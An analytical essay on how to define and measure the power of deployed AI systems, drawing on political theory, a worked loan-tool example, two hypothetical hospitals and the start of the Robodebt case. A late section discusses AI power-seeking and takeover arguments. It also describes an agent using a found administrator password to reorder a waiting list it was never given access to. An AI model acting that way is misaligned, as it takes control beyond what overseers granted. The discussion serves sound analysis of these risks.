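# Defining and measuring the power of AI systems in institutions and law

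## What power is and how it differs from capability

An AI system's power is its ability to shape decisions, trigger the use of money, staff and machinery, and change outcomes in the place where people use it. Banks, welfare offices, courts and employers use such systems, and some laws now apply only where a system has enough influence on a decision. Anyone who applies those laws, or compares one institution's systems with another's, has to know what influence is and how to recognise it. Political scientists debated the same questions about presidents, senators and city elites in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of the useful concepts come from that debate.

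Power differs from skill at a task. Suppose a ministry pays for one of the strongest language models on the market. The model can summarise case law, draft a budget and find the errors in a contract faster than anyone on the staff, and nobody ever opens it. Suppose also that a credit bureau computes a score from five facts about each borrower, using a formula that would fit on an index card. The score predicts default only slightly better than guesswork, but every lender in the country turns away anyone who falls below 600. The language model changes nothing at the ministry, while the score settles who can buy a house. (Real credit scores are more refined, and a German one has reached the courts.)

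An *AI model* is the trained program alone, without data, tools or a task. An *AI system* is a model or other automated procedure together with the data, software and tools through which it works. A *deployment* is the use of a system in a particular institution, with particular permissions, procedures and people around it. *Capability* is what a model or system can do when someone gives it a task, as tests measure it, and *AI power* is the capacity of a deployed system to shape decisions, mobilise resources and change outcomes. The ministry therefore has a highly capable model in a deployment without power. If a minister ordered the staff to clear every contract with the model, the system's power would increase sharply without any change in its capability.

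The crude score belongs in the discussion even though few engineers would call it AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that the label matters little, because a deep neural network, a simple logistic regression and a symbolic program raise many of the same ethical and political questions once they automate something important. How an organisation uses the output does matter. Tumin and Edelmann (2025) observe in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that forecasts have limited power while they "merely decorate a report", and much more once an organisation ties them to thresholds, alerts and queues.

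### From Weber to Lukes

Sociologists still favour the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power. Who Rules America's *Studying power* uses a translation that defines power as the chance that a person or group will realise its own will in a social action, even against the resistance of others who take part. If a bank's head office wants fewer risky mortgages and achieves this by imposing a score that the branch managers dislike, it has power in this sense. The score has no power in this sense, because it has no will to realise.

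*The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper by the American political scientist Robert Dahl, defines power by a comparison rather than by will. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic that would have gone straight ahead does have some power over the drivers. By the same test, a lending tool has power over a loan officer if its warning leads the officer to refuse an applicant whom the officer would otherwise have accepted.

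Dahl's followers looked for power in open disputes and counted who won. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) objected that this misses whatever never comes to a dispute. People can also use power to confine decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures, a practice Bachrach and Baratz named nondecision-making. Software that sorts work has a similar effect without anyone manipulating the process. If a tax office's system ranks 50,000 returns by suspicion and the inspectors have time for 500, they may judge each of the 500 completely independently, but nobody decides anything about the other 49,500.

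In *Power*, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005) questions whether power needs a conflict at all, open or hidden. It may work by securing consent, so that no conflict arises, and he holds that it is "at its most effective when least observable". For example, a chat assistant might tell its users for years that sensible people take out a certain kind of loan. The users ask for that loan and the lender grants it, so an investigator who looks for a disagreement will not find one.

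This last account is the hardest to test because shaped consent is difficult to distinguish from ordinary consent. Lukes recounts that Bachrach and Baratz, under pressure from critics, conceded that researchers must treat consensus as genuine when they can observe no conflict. Lukes rejects this position, but rejecting it does not provide a way to tell the two kinds of consent apart. Testing is somewhat easier with software than with a ruling class, because an operator can vary what the assistant tells different users and compare what they later ask for. Lazar notes that these technologies make social experiments possible on a massive scale. However, usually only the operator can run them.

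Theorists disagree about whether a score or a chatbot can hold power over anybody. Dahl limits power to relations among human beings and the bodies they form, and Lukes attributes it only to agents, individual or collective, who can typically choose whether to use it. Lazar argues that some AI systems can hold power too. A system that applies pre-programmed rules may be a mere tool, in which case the people who put it in place hold the power. But Lazar thinks a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control, whether or not it is conscious or morally responsible. The index-card score fails these conditions, but Lazar thinks ChatGPT and Claude meet them.

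The dispute matters less for measuring power than for deciding who is responsible for its effects. Dahl's measure of the amount of power, set out below, does not depend on A's intentions. An auditor can find out how far a credit score changes lending without first settling whether the power belongs to the score, the bureau that sells it or the banks that follow it.

### Capacity, exercise and resources

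People confuse capability with power partly because the word "power" has both a broad and a narrow sense. In its most general sense, which Lukes adapts from John Locke, power is the ability to make, receive or resist a change. A model that can translate Hungarian has power in this sense, which theorists call "power to". They use "power over" for the narrower ability to constrain other people's choices and so secure their compliance. Capability tests measure part of "power to" but cannot measure "power over", because the people whose choices would be constrained are not in the test.

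The philosopher Peter Morriss warned against two shortcuts in measuring power. One is the exercise fallacy, which equates power with the events in which it shows. Lukes accuses Dahl and his school of this fallacy because they equated being powerful with winning, and he insists that power is a potential that may never be realized. For example, a fraud system might have permission to freeze any customer's account but freeze none in its first month. A count of frozen accounts would put its power at zero, even though it could have frozen any account.

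The vehicle fallacy equates power with the resources it rests on. Lukes gives the example of the United States in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, where military superiority did not amount to power. In AI, the same mistake is to infer power from the number of chips, the size of the model or the procurement budget, when a model can sit unused, as in the ministry example. For Lukes, resources are still a clue to where power lies, and watching someone use power can show that they have it, but power is not the same as either.

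Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that the second shortcut is a fallacy. He argues that resources do measure power if they are measured relationally, as the power of money depends on how much everybody else has. This is a good objection, and it improves the inventory. The fact that the bureau holds data on 60 million borrowers reveals little about its power. It is much more informative to add that no lender can get such data from anyone else, because this describes the bureau's position relative to the people who depend on it.

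Morriss also distinguished ability from ableness. In Lukes's summary, ability is what an agent can do across a range of standard circumstances, and ableness is what it can do under the conditions that currently hold. A legislator whose vote breaks a tie has ableness that may disappear at the next vote. Capability tests are meant to measure something like ability. AI power in a deployment is closer to ableness, and can disappear as soon as the lenders drop their cut-off of 600.

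### Authority, legal power and influence

In institutions, "power" can also mean formal authority, the right to make decisions, which a law, contract or internal rule gives to a person or body. For example, a bank's rules may let a loan officer approve loans of up to 50,000 euros.

Legal power is the ability to change someone's legal rights or duties by an act. This strict sense of the term comes from the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, who in 1913 distinguished the different things lawyers meant by "a right". If one person has the power to change another's legal position, the second person has what Hohfeld called a liability. When a bank officer signs a loan agreement on the bank's behalf, the bank acquires a duty to pay out the loan and the borrower a duty to repay it. Legal power and formal authority usually occur together, but not always. If the officer breaks the bank's rules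 by signing for 80,000 euros, the signature may still bind the bank in many legal systems if the borrower had good reason to rely on it.

De facto influence is the difference that someone or something makes to decisions in practice, whatever the rules say. Dahl illustrates it with an imaginary XYZ Corporation. Its top officials immediately follow every policy the president announces, so the president seems to run the firm. But the head of the sales department turns out to have proposed each policy to the president beforehand. Lukes similarly notes that people dealing with officials need to know both the officials' formal powers and what they can actually do for or to them.

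A lending tool can be in the same position as Dahl's head of sales. Only the loan officer has the formal authority to decide and the legal power to sign. But if the officer signs whatever the tool recommends, the tool has the influence, and neither the organisation chart nor the loan agreement will show it.

### The dimensions of power

Dahl considered the statement that A has power over B not very informative or even very accurate. A fuller statement has four parts. The *base* is the resources A can exploit. An American president's base in dealing with a senator includes patronage, the veto and standing with the electorate. The base is inert until A uses it, and the *means* are the ways A does so, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The *scope* is the set of B's responses that A can affect, such as passing a bill, killing it or holding hearings. The *degree*, as later writers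 call what Dahl called the amount, is a probability. Dahl's example is a nine in ten chance that the Senate will let a veto stand if the president promises judgeships to five key senators.

Later work added *domain*, the number of people the power affects. Bachrach and Baratz describe the chairman of the House Committee on Ways and Means as having narrow scope, because his power is mainly over fiscal affairs, but enormous domain, because federal taxes affect nearly everyone. In 1962, the economist John Harsanyi added the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of refusing.

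For a bank's lending tool, the base is the borrower data, the rule that every application must pass through the tool, and any trust loan officers place in it. The means might be a red or green flag on the screen. The scope is approval or refusal, and perhaps also the interest rate. The domain is everyone who applies. Running the tool costs the bank a few cents a file. If an officer departs from the recommendation (an *override*), they have to justify the decision in writing and explain it again if the borrower defaults.

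Bachrach and Baratz reserve the word "power" for cases where one party gives way to another for fear of a sanction. By that standard, a tool that cannot threaten anyone has at most influence. But the bank's management can threaten its officers, and it has attached a mild sanction to the tool's output by requiring only officers who disagree to give their reasons on a form. Without the form, officers may well follow the tool less often, even if it is just as accurate.

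The dimensions of power do not add up to a single figure. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought no one could say which had more power without first deciding to treat the two relationships as comparable, and that decision depends on the purpose of the inquiry. If scope and respondents are the same, the higher degree means more power. Otherwise, there is no natural way to rank, for example, a tool that determines nearly every overdraft limit against one that sways one mortgage decision in ten.

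### Degree, worked through for a loan tool

Dahl's basic measure of degree is the probability that B responds when A acts, minus the probability when A does nothing. In studying the Senate he needed a version for people who can work for a bill, work against it or stay out. Write p1 for the probability that the bill passes if a senator works for it, p2 if the senator works against it, and p3 if the senator does nothing. The senator's power in support is p1 − p3 and the power in opposition is p3 − p2. Add the two together and p3 cancels, leaving p1 − p2. A lending tool rarely does nothing, so this second version fits it well:

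degree = (probability of the outcome when the system recommends it) − (probability of the outcome when the system recommends the opposite)

The value is 1 if the officer always does what the tool recommends and 0 if the recommendation makes no difference. It is negative if the officer distrusts the tool so much that recommending an action makes the officer less likely to take it. Dahl illustrated negative power with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

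At a hypothetical bank, an AI tool advises loan officers on borderline applications, which a careful officer could either approve or refuse. Officers approve 80% of these applications when the tool recommends approval and 20% when it recommends refusal. The degree of the tool's power is therefore 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, meaning that out of every 100 borderline applicants, 60 more get a loan if the tool recommends approval than if it recommends refusal. If officers would approve 70% without the tool, its power to get applicants accepted is only 0.10 (0.80 − 0.70), and its power to get them refused is 0.50 (0.70 − 0.20). The total of 0.60 is correct, but it doesn't show that most of the tool's power is to get applicants refused.

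Most applications are clearly strong or clearly weak. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 in a month, and the officers approve the strongest 600 and refuse the weakest 250 whatever the tool recommends.

| Type of file | Applications | Tool recommends approval for | Officers approve if the tool is in favour | Officers approve if the tool is against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 600 | 100% | 100% |
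| Borderline | 150 | 75 | 80% | 20% |
| Weak | 250 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Officers and the tool agree on all 850 of the strong and weak files and on 120 of the 150 borderline ones, so the bank can report 97% agreement. Used carelessly, the formula gives a similarly high figure. Officers approved 98% of the applications that the tool favoured (660 of 675) and 5% of those it opposed (15 of 325), a gap of 0.93. Both figures make it look as though the tool controls the bank's decisions.

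The tool favoured strong files and opposed weak ones, and the officers would have done the same without it. The formula compares what would happen to the same files under opposite recommendations. The officers would have approved 720 of the 1,000 files if the tool had recommended approving all of them, and 630 if it had recommended refusing all of them. The difference is 90 loans in 1,000, a degree of 0.09.

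The agreement rate can also understate the tool's influence. At another bank, the files are so thin that officers rely entirely on the tool, though without much confidence in it. They approve 70% of applications when it recommends approval and 30% when it recommends refusal, whatever is in the file. Agreement is only 70%, but the degree is 0.40, more than four times as high as at the bank with near-perfect agreement.

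Scholars of power discussed this problem long before lending tools existed. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who would have obeyed an unarmed sentry, so the threat doesn't explain why he halted. *Power and luck* (2012) sets out the argument of the political theorist Brian Barry, who named the two components luck and decisiveness. Luck is the chance that an actor gets the outcome it wants without doing anything, and decisiveness is how much trying improves that chance. On the strong and weak files, the first bank's tool has luck but no decisiveness.

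A tool and the officers who use it can also agree because the officers influence the tool. Dahl worried about a similar case, a senator he called the chameleon, who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. A ranking based on votes would put this senator at the top, although the Senate has power over the senator. A tool trained on officers' past decisions is similar. The better it predicts their decisions, the more they agree with it, even if it changes few of those decisions. A vendor can produce much the same result by adjusting the cut-off until the officers stop overriding the tool. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that Congress will like, and whose perfect record is therefore no evidence of power over Congress.

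Dahl met this problem in practice when he and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. No systematic record existed of what senators had done before each vote, so the researchers had to treat the votes themselves as evidence of earlier positions. This meant they could not separate influential senators from chameleons, who predicted the outcome and voted with it. A bank that logs only the tool's recommendation and the final decision has the same problem. It may not even know which came first, and Dahl made it a condition of power that A act before B responds. If an officer decides from the file and opens the tool afterwards to complete the form, the bank's log will record agreement with a tool that had no part in the decision.

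Better records would solve some of this. Officers can enter a provisional decision before the recommendation appears, and the bank can then count how often they change it and in which direction. Or the bank can give comparable officers the same old files with opposite recommendations, assigned at random, and apply the formula directly. The experiment has to use closed cases because reversing recommendations on live applications would deny some applicants loans they would otherwise get. But officers may defer to the recommendation either more or less than they would when a loan is at stake.

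## Proposed definitions of AI power and what each one counts

Dahl's formula measures how much a tool's recommendation changes a decision. It leaves open whether the power belongs to the tool, to the organisation that uses it, or to the two together with their staff and rules. It also cannot be applied to a system that could affect people but has not yet done so. Several writers have proposed definitions of power with AI in mind, and they disagree on both points.

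Two hypothetical hospitals, Ashby and Kingsmead, illustrate the disagreements. Both have bought the same triage model to help sort emergency patients by urgency. The model uses a patient's age, symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and medical records to estimate their chance of needing intensive care within a day. At Ashby, nurses sort patients by their own judgement, and the estimates appear only in a monthly report to managers. At Kingsmead, the estimates determine the order in which doctors see patients. An estimate above 30% also triggers a page to a senior doctor, and a nurse who wants to move a patient up the queue has to phone the head of the shift. The model is equally accurate at both hospitals.

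### From capability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They thought the debate about superintelligence was wrong to focus on intelligence, which is hard to define across species and can't be measured on a single scale. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, quotes this passage and answers with the joke that, by the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human being, because size has no single scale either. A long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

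Power is also hard to compare across cases. Dahl could not rank his power over ten students against that of the New Haven police over drivers. Power is still worth studying because much has to happen before a gain in capability affects society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. In medicine these limits include malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, traces Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who expect superintelligence to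 the assumption that more capable models will be more powerful, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not make.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic to explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly, an example AI Futures Project also quotes. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The example also shows that a tool can fail at its task and still have some power, since an alert takes up a physician's attention whether or not the patient has sepsis.

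By this account, Ashby's model is capable but has no power, because the organisation never adapted to it, while Kingsmead's has power because it has changed how the department works. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask how technology affects humanity's power, so they would credit the gain to people. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique that appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, objects that this settles the matter by definition, because if the unit is always a human with AI, any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human. The objection is fair for Kingsmead, because a total for "humanity" hides the transfer of some control over the queue from the nurses to the hospital.

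Tumin and Edelmann, in *AI Power at Tempo* (2026), describe in more detail what connects a model to its effects. They call it a *harness*. An early version lists its parts as memory, tools, permissions, escalation paths, verification routines, feedback loops and "encoded intent", meaning an organisation's purpose in a form that software can carry out. At Kingsmead the harness includes the 30% threshold, the pager, the link to the queue and the rule about phoning. At Ashby it is little more than a monthly email.

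Tumin and Edelmann hold that AI becomes power only through *conversion*, the process by which a harness turns capability into outcomes. Conversion requires a clear objective, the capacity to carry it out, and the authority and legitimacy to act. The April 2026 version of the paper supports this with a randomised trial of 515 firms. They read the trial as confirming that the value of AI is limited by managers' ability to discover where in production they can use it, rather than by access to the technology.

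Tumin and Edelmann also hold that AI has much of its effect before anyone makes a formal choice, through rankings, defaults, thresholds and queues. They call this *anticipatory influence*. For example, doctors at Kingsmead are free to decide how to treat each patient, but the queue has already determined which patient is in the room. In their 2025 paper, they reserve the term *pre-emptive power* for systems that can also act on their forecasts, alone or with people. Kingsmead's system does this when it pages a senior doctor before anyone has noticed that a patient is getting worse.

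Tumin and Edelmann add pre-emptive power to the three kinds described by Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes, arguing that the older accounts assume human institutions set the agenda at roughly human speed. A queue probably doesn't need a new category, because a triage nurse also determines who waits, and Bachrach and Baratz's concept of nondecisions already includes much of what pre-emptive power describes. But the new category leads to sound advice, which is that an auditor of Kingsmead should examine the threshold and the queue before the doctors' decisions.

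A more serious difficulty is that Tumin and Edelmann define conversion as producing outcomes of value. They list an algorithm from the health company Optum among their failures of conversion. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a healthcare algorithm of this kind, which hospitals relied on to decide who should get resources. It used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, and because less money had been spent on Black patients' care, it underestimated how ill they were. If AI becomes power only through successful conversion, this algorithm had no power, even though hospitals used it to allocate care. A usable definition therefore has to count harmful outcomes as well as valuable ones.

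*Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in *AI and Ethics*, rates an AI across many settings rather than within one organisation. It criticises the usual concept of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do, for leaving out other agents. A system that plans well on its own may achieve little when rivals block it. The paper proposes *power-intelligence*, the capacity to exert influence across a class of similar settings that contain other agents. This is one of several attempts to formalise an agent's power. The paper defines an AI as dangerous if it has high power-intelligence and its relations with other agents, such as competition or dependence, might give it an incentive to harm them.

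Moving the triage model from Ashby to Kingsmead would not change its power-intelligence, because the measure covers the whole class of settings. The measure is close to what Morriss called ability, and it suits people who want to know which systems to worry about before anyone deploys them. It would not help Kingsmead's board find out how much the queue depends on the model. The triage model also would not count as dangerous, since it has no rivals and gains nothing by harming anyone, even though a systematic error in its estimates could kill patients.

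### Who holds the power

In most of Lazar's examples, people and organisations use AI to exercise power. When a health service uses a decision tool to allocate care, the service has power over those who get care and those who do not. Lazar distinguishes three ways to exercise power: affecting people's interests directly, changing their options, and shaping their beliefs and desires. Kingsmead affects its patients' interests when it makes them wait, and it changes its nurses' options by making it harder to move someone up.

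Lazar also measures power somewhat differently from Dahl. For Lazar, the degree of power depends on how substantial and robust its effects are, so power over whether someone lives has a higher degree than power over which advertisements they see. Scope is the share of a person's life that the power reaches. Kingsmead therefore has power of high degree and narrow scope over someone who arrives with chest pain. Lazar's third measure is concentration, the number of people one party has power over, and he points out that tiny effects on many people can add up. If a change to the model made 80,000 patients a year each wait three minutes longer, few would notice, but together they would wait an extra 4,000 hours a year.

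Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber's definition and treat power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours. In their account, AI enables a government, company or small group to gain such power. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues also treat people, in their case stakeholder groups, as the holders of power in their proposed index of power disparities. On this view, the triage model is a tool, like the pager.

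Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call some AI systems a fourth societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises, and reject comparing them to instruments. By their test, something functions as an actor when others have to adapt their behaviour to it, treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. An AI system has identifiable boundaries and outputs, whereas a market, which also shapes behaviour, does not qualify because it has no clear boundaries and produces no decisions that anyone can trace back to it.

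They sort the power of all four actors into five kinds:

- *Economic* power allocates or withholds resources and incentives.
- *Epistemic* power controls data and what people treat as fact.
- *Narrative* power shapes how people interpret the facts.
- *Authoritative* power secures compliance because people accept it as legitimate.
- *Physical* power applies force or restricts movement.

Kingsmead's model has economic power over beds and staff time, and epistemic power over which patients count as urgent. It also has authoritative power if the nurses follow it because they think that's right. Ashby's model has at most a little epistemic power, and only if a manager reads the report.

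Whether anyone can easily bypass a system depends on who is trying, so the test gives a definite answer only for a named party. A patient at Kingsmead cannot bypass the queue, but a nurse can with a phone call, and the board could cancel the contract. The same is true of one of the paper's own cases, an algorithm the UK government used in 2020 to grade students whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools. The students could not bypass it, but after a public outcry the government abandoned it and went back to teachers' assessments. The algorithm was therefore an actor in relation to the students and a tool in relation to the government.

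### What arguments about catastrophe need

Some writers who fear that AI systems could take control from humanity need a definition that helps them judge whether a system could gain influence in one place and use it in another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses a definition from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money is an example. The argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is that some systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, and power helps with almost any goal, so many of those systems will try to get it. The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on whether future systems will choose their actions to promote goals.

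Bales adds that people do not necessarily lose out when AI gains power. A good basketball coach, for example, does not disempower the players, because they have agreed to the coach's power and the coach uses it to improve their skills and careers. Bales separates three losses that an AI takeover might cause. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, *incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical losses would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

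Neither hospital's model has power in Carlsmith's sense, because control of a queue gives it nothing that it could use for another purpose. Applied to the two hospitals, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition of power | Ashby (monthly report) | Kingsmead (queue and pager) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to modify one's environment | Capability without power | More power for the hospital |
| Conversion through a harness | No power | Pre-emptive power, which belongs to the whole arrangement |
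| Power-intelligence | Same rating as at Kingsmead | Same rating as at Ashby |
| Power exercised by means of AI | Hardly any | Power for the hospital over patients and nurses |
| Fourth societal actor | A tool | An actor to patients, a tool to the board |
| A resource for many objectives | No power | No power |

Much of the disagreement about Kingsmead is over who has the power, which makes no difference to a study of waiting times. Power-intelligence and Carlsmith's resource differ from the other definitions in substance. They describe what an AI could achieve across settings or carry from one to another, so they do not distinguish between the two hospitals and would not draw attention to a fault in Kingsmead's queue.

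### What follows if power depends on deployment

If a system's power depends on its deployment, the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Suppose an update makes the triage model underestimate heart attacks in women under 50. At Ashby, a manager may notice an odd figure in the monthly report, while at Kingsmead, women with heart attacks wait behind patients with broken wrists. Testing the model before its sale could have found the error, but would have given the same result for both hospitals.

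The people responsible for such a system therefore have to check permissions and reliance as well as test results. Kingsmead can find the permissions in its software settings, which let the model reorder the queue and page a doctor. Reliance is harder to establish, and people may have access to a model without relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

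Estimates of how much doctors rely on AI vary widely. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% reported in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. A doctor on its team describes colleagues who type in a treatment plan and ask the AI to check it for red flags. The two surveys covered different uses, and neither shows how many treatments changed because of the AI's answer, which is needed to calculate a degree of power.

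A list of permissions also leaves out doctors' use of chatbots, which AI Futures Project stresses has mostly bypassed institutions. When a doctor at Ashby describes a patient to a chatbot on their own phone, there is no contract, settings or log that the hospital can inspect. Ashby's managers may believe that AI has no power in their emergency department in a week when it has changed several diagnoses.

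A definition based on deployment also covers a gradual loss of control in which nobody is hostile. Suppose that when Kingsmead adopted the model, the nurses could sort a full waiting room without it in 20 minutes. Five years later, half of the nurses have never sorted patients without the model, and the bed-planning software uses its estimates. When the hospital switches the model off for a test, sorting the same number of patients takes two hours. The board still has the right to cancel the contract, but doing so would now put patients at risk. The hospital would lose more by refusing to use the model than it would have five years earlier, which Harsanyi counted as a dimension of power, even though the model has not changed.

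Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe the same process in general terms. Organisations redesign procedures around a system's outputs, staff become expert at working with it, and other technology is built on the assumption that it will keep running. Stead and Hobbs extend the concern to whole societies. Rulers have needed people as workers, soldiers and officials, and this need has given people a stake in how they are ruled. If AI did that work, people could lose that stake. Bales mentions another route, in which the spread of AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and steer, but he sets this aside to focus on takeover. A definition limited to systems that seek power would exclude all of these processes.

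Regular switch-off tests would help to detect nurses' dependence on the model. Kingsmead could record how long its nurses take to sort patients without the model and how often they get the urgent cases right, then compare the results from year to year. The hospital would need extra staff for the test, which might make the nurses look less dependent than they are, especially on a quiet day.

### Can something without intentions hold power?

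Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, as under Weber's, only an actor that prefers some outcomes to others can have power. The triage model has no such preferences, so calling it powerful would be a loose way of saying that Kingsmead is powerful.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply by comparing AI to companies. Courts and governments came to treat companies as actors because people already had to negotiate with them, regulate them and hold them to account, and nobody first had to show that a company had a mind. Their claim about AI likewise concerns how it functions in institutions, and they take no position on whether it is conscious or should count as a legal person.

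The comparison supports only part of their claim. Others may have to reckon with an AI system, as they do with a company, but they cannot hold it to account. A company has assets that a court can seize and directors who can explain a decision or change a policy. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems cannot do such things, and they describe AI's legitimacy as derived entirely from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. If the triage model harms a patient, the patient can sue Kingsmead or the vendor.

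Intentions may also come in degrees. Bales discusses a view, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, that a system must care about something to have goals, and that caring would require a body and a place in a social world. He doubts that the argument is decisive, because future systems might meet the condition, and because a system that is goal-driven in a weaker sense may be enough to raise the worries about AI power. A software agent that tries one method after another until it has booked a flight is goal-driven in some weaker sense, but the triage model is not, because it produces an estimate and stops.

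By Lazar's test, a system under someone else's effective control does not hold power itself. Kingsmead's model fails the test at first because the board can switch it off at any time. After five years of growing dependence on the model, the board's control is much less effective. The model is therefore closer to holding power, even though it has no more intentions than it had at the start.

The best reason not to require intention in a definition of power is the healthcare algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. The algorithm used spending as a stand-in for need, and which of these patients got extra care depended on that choice. Nothing in the case suggests that anyone meant to give them less help, and the algorithm could not mean to do anything. If power required an intention to bring about the outcome, nobody and nothing exercised power over them.

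But saying "the algorithm had the power" could excuse the people who chose the stand-in, bought the product or failed to check it. Lazar opens his chapter with the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 warning that a tool can become a master, "not because it has a will but because man has not". A complaint about Kingsmead's queue should therefore name the person who set the 30% threshold and the board that approved the rule about phoning, and state how the model's estimates affected the order of patients.

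### Could a capable system win its own power?

Ashby's triage model will never connect itself to the queue, but a much more capable system might find a way, so its current lack of permissions would offer little reassurance. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) defines advanced capability in terms of power. An AI system has it if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when performed at an advanced level. Such a system would be dangerous because of what it can do, and a study of its first deployment could miss that danger.

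*AI is not normal technology* argues that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because a person also needs courage and goals. Computers might still gain power, on this argument, because they do not need courage, people will give them goals, and they can hire both people and other AIs. AI Futures Project expects AI labs to use superintelligence to remove the obstacles that slow other technologies, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In this account the labs decide how to use the AI, so at that stage the power would be theirs as much as the system's.

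Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, questions the link between the two. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that the world's most powerful people are plainly not its best reasoners. *AI is not normal technology* responds that powerful people add to their own intelligence in the only way they can, by hiring all the physicists. This shows that people can use power to obtain intelligence, but an answer to Patel would have to show that they can use intelligence to obtain power.

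Narayanan and Kapoor rely on external limits. An AI that redesigns itself can become more capable, but it cannot change a hospital's rules or the law on medical devices by doing so. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems builds a better one.

The weakness of this reply is that most external limits depend on people, who can be persuaded. A hospital's rules, for example, last only as long as its managers keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In response, *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, when it tailored its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. The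 study shows that the strength of an external limit depends partly on the capability of the system it limits, but it does not refute the prediction, because changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting a hospital director to hand over the queue.

A deployment-based definition can account for this by treating capability as a cause of power. An AI system can gain access in at least three ways. People may give it more because it works well, it may persuade them to, or it may take access that nobody granted. For example, a software agent assigned to format Ashby's monthly report might find an administrator's password in an old file and use it to reorder the waiting list. In each case, the system's power increases when the deployment changes. The definition therefore correctly describes the system's power on any given date, but it does not predict how much power the system will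 have the following month.

Predicting what an AI system could do requires capability tests. The triage model's list of permissions will stay accurate until someone at the hospital changes them. For an agent that can search files, write code and send messages, the list covers only what it is allowed to do. Ashby would also have to find out what the agent could reach from the hospital's network and whether it has the skill to get there. Two agents with identical permissions may differ greatly in what they can reach, and the hospital cannot tell them apart without testing them.

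## Robodebt in Australia, a simple calculation that raised debts at scale

Robodebt, the automated scheme the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments from 2015 to 2019, had almost no capabilities to test. The software contained no learned model, and its main step was to divide a person's annual earnings by the number of fortnights in the year. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who says it "was not technically an AI system". But the government used it to claim nearly 1.8 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis. Robodebt is therefore a good test case for defining a system's power by how it is deployed.

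### From tax record to debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency. By law, the benefit for each fortnight depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the year, and the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years. According to the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if this did not explain the discrepancy, required the employer to give more exact figures.

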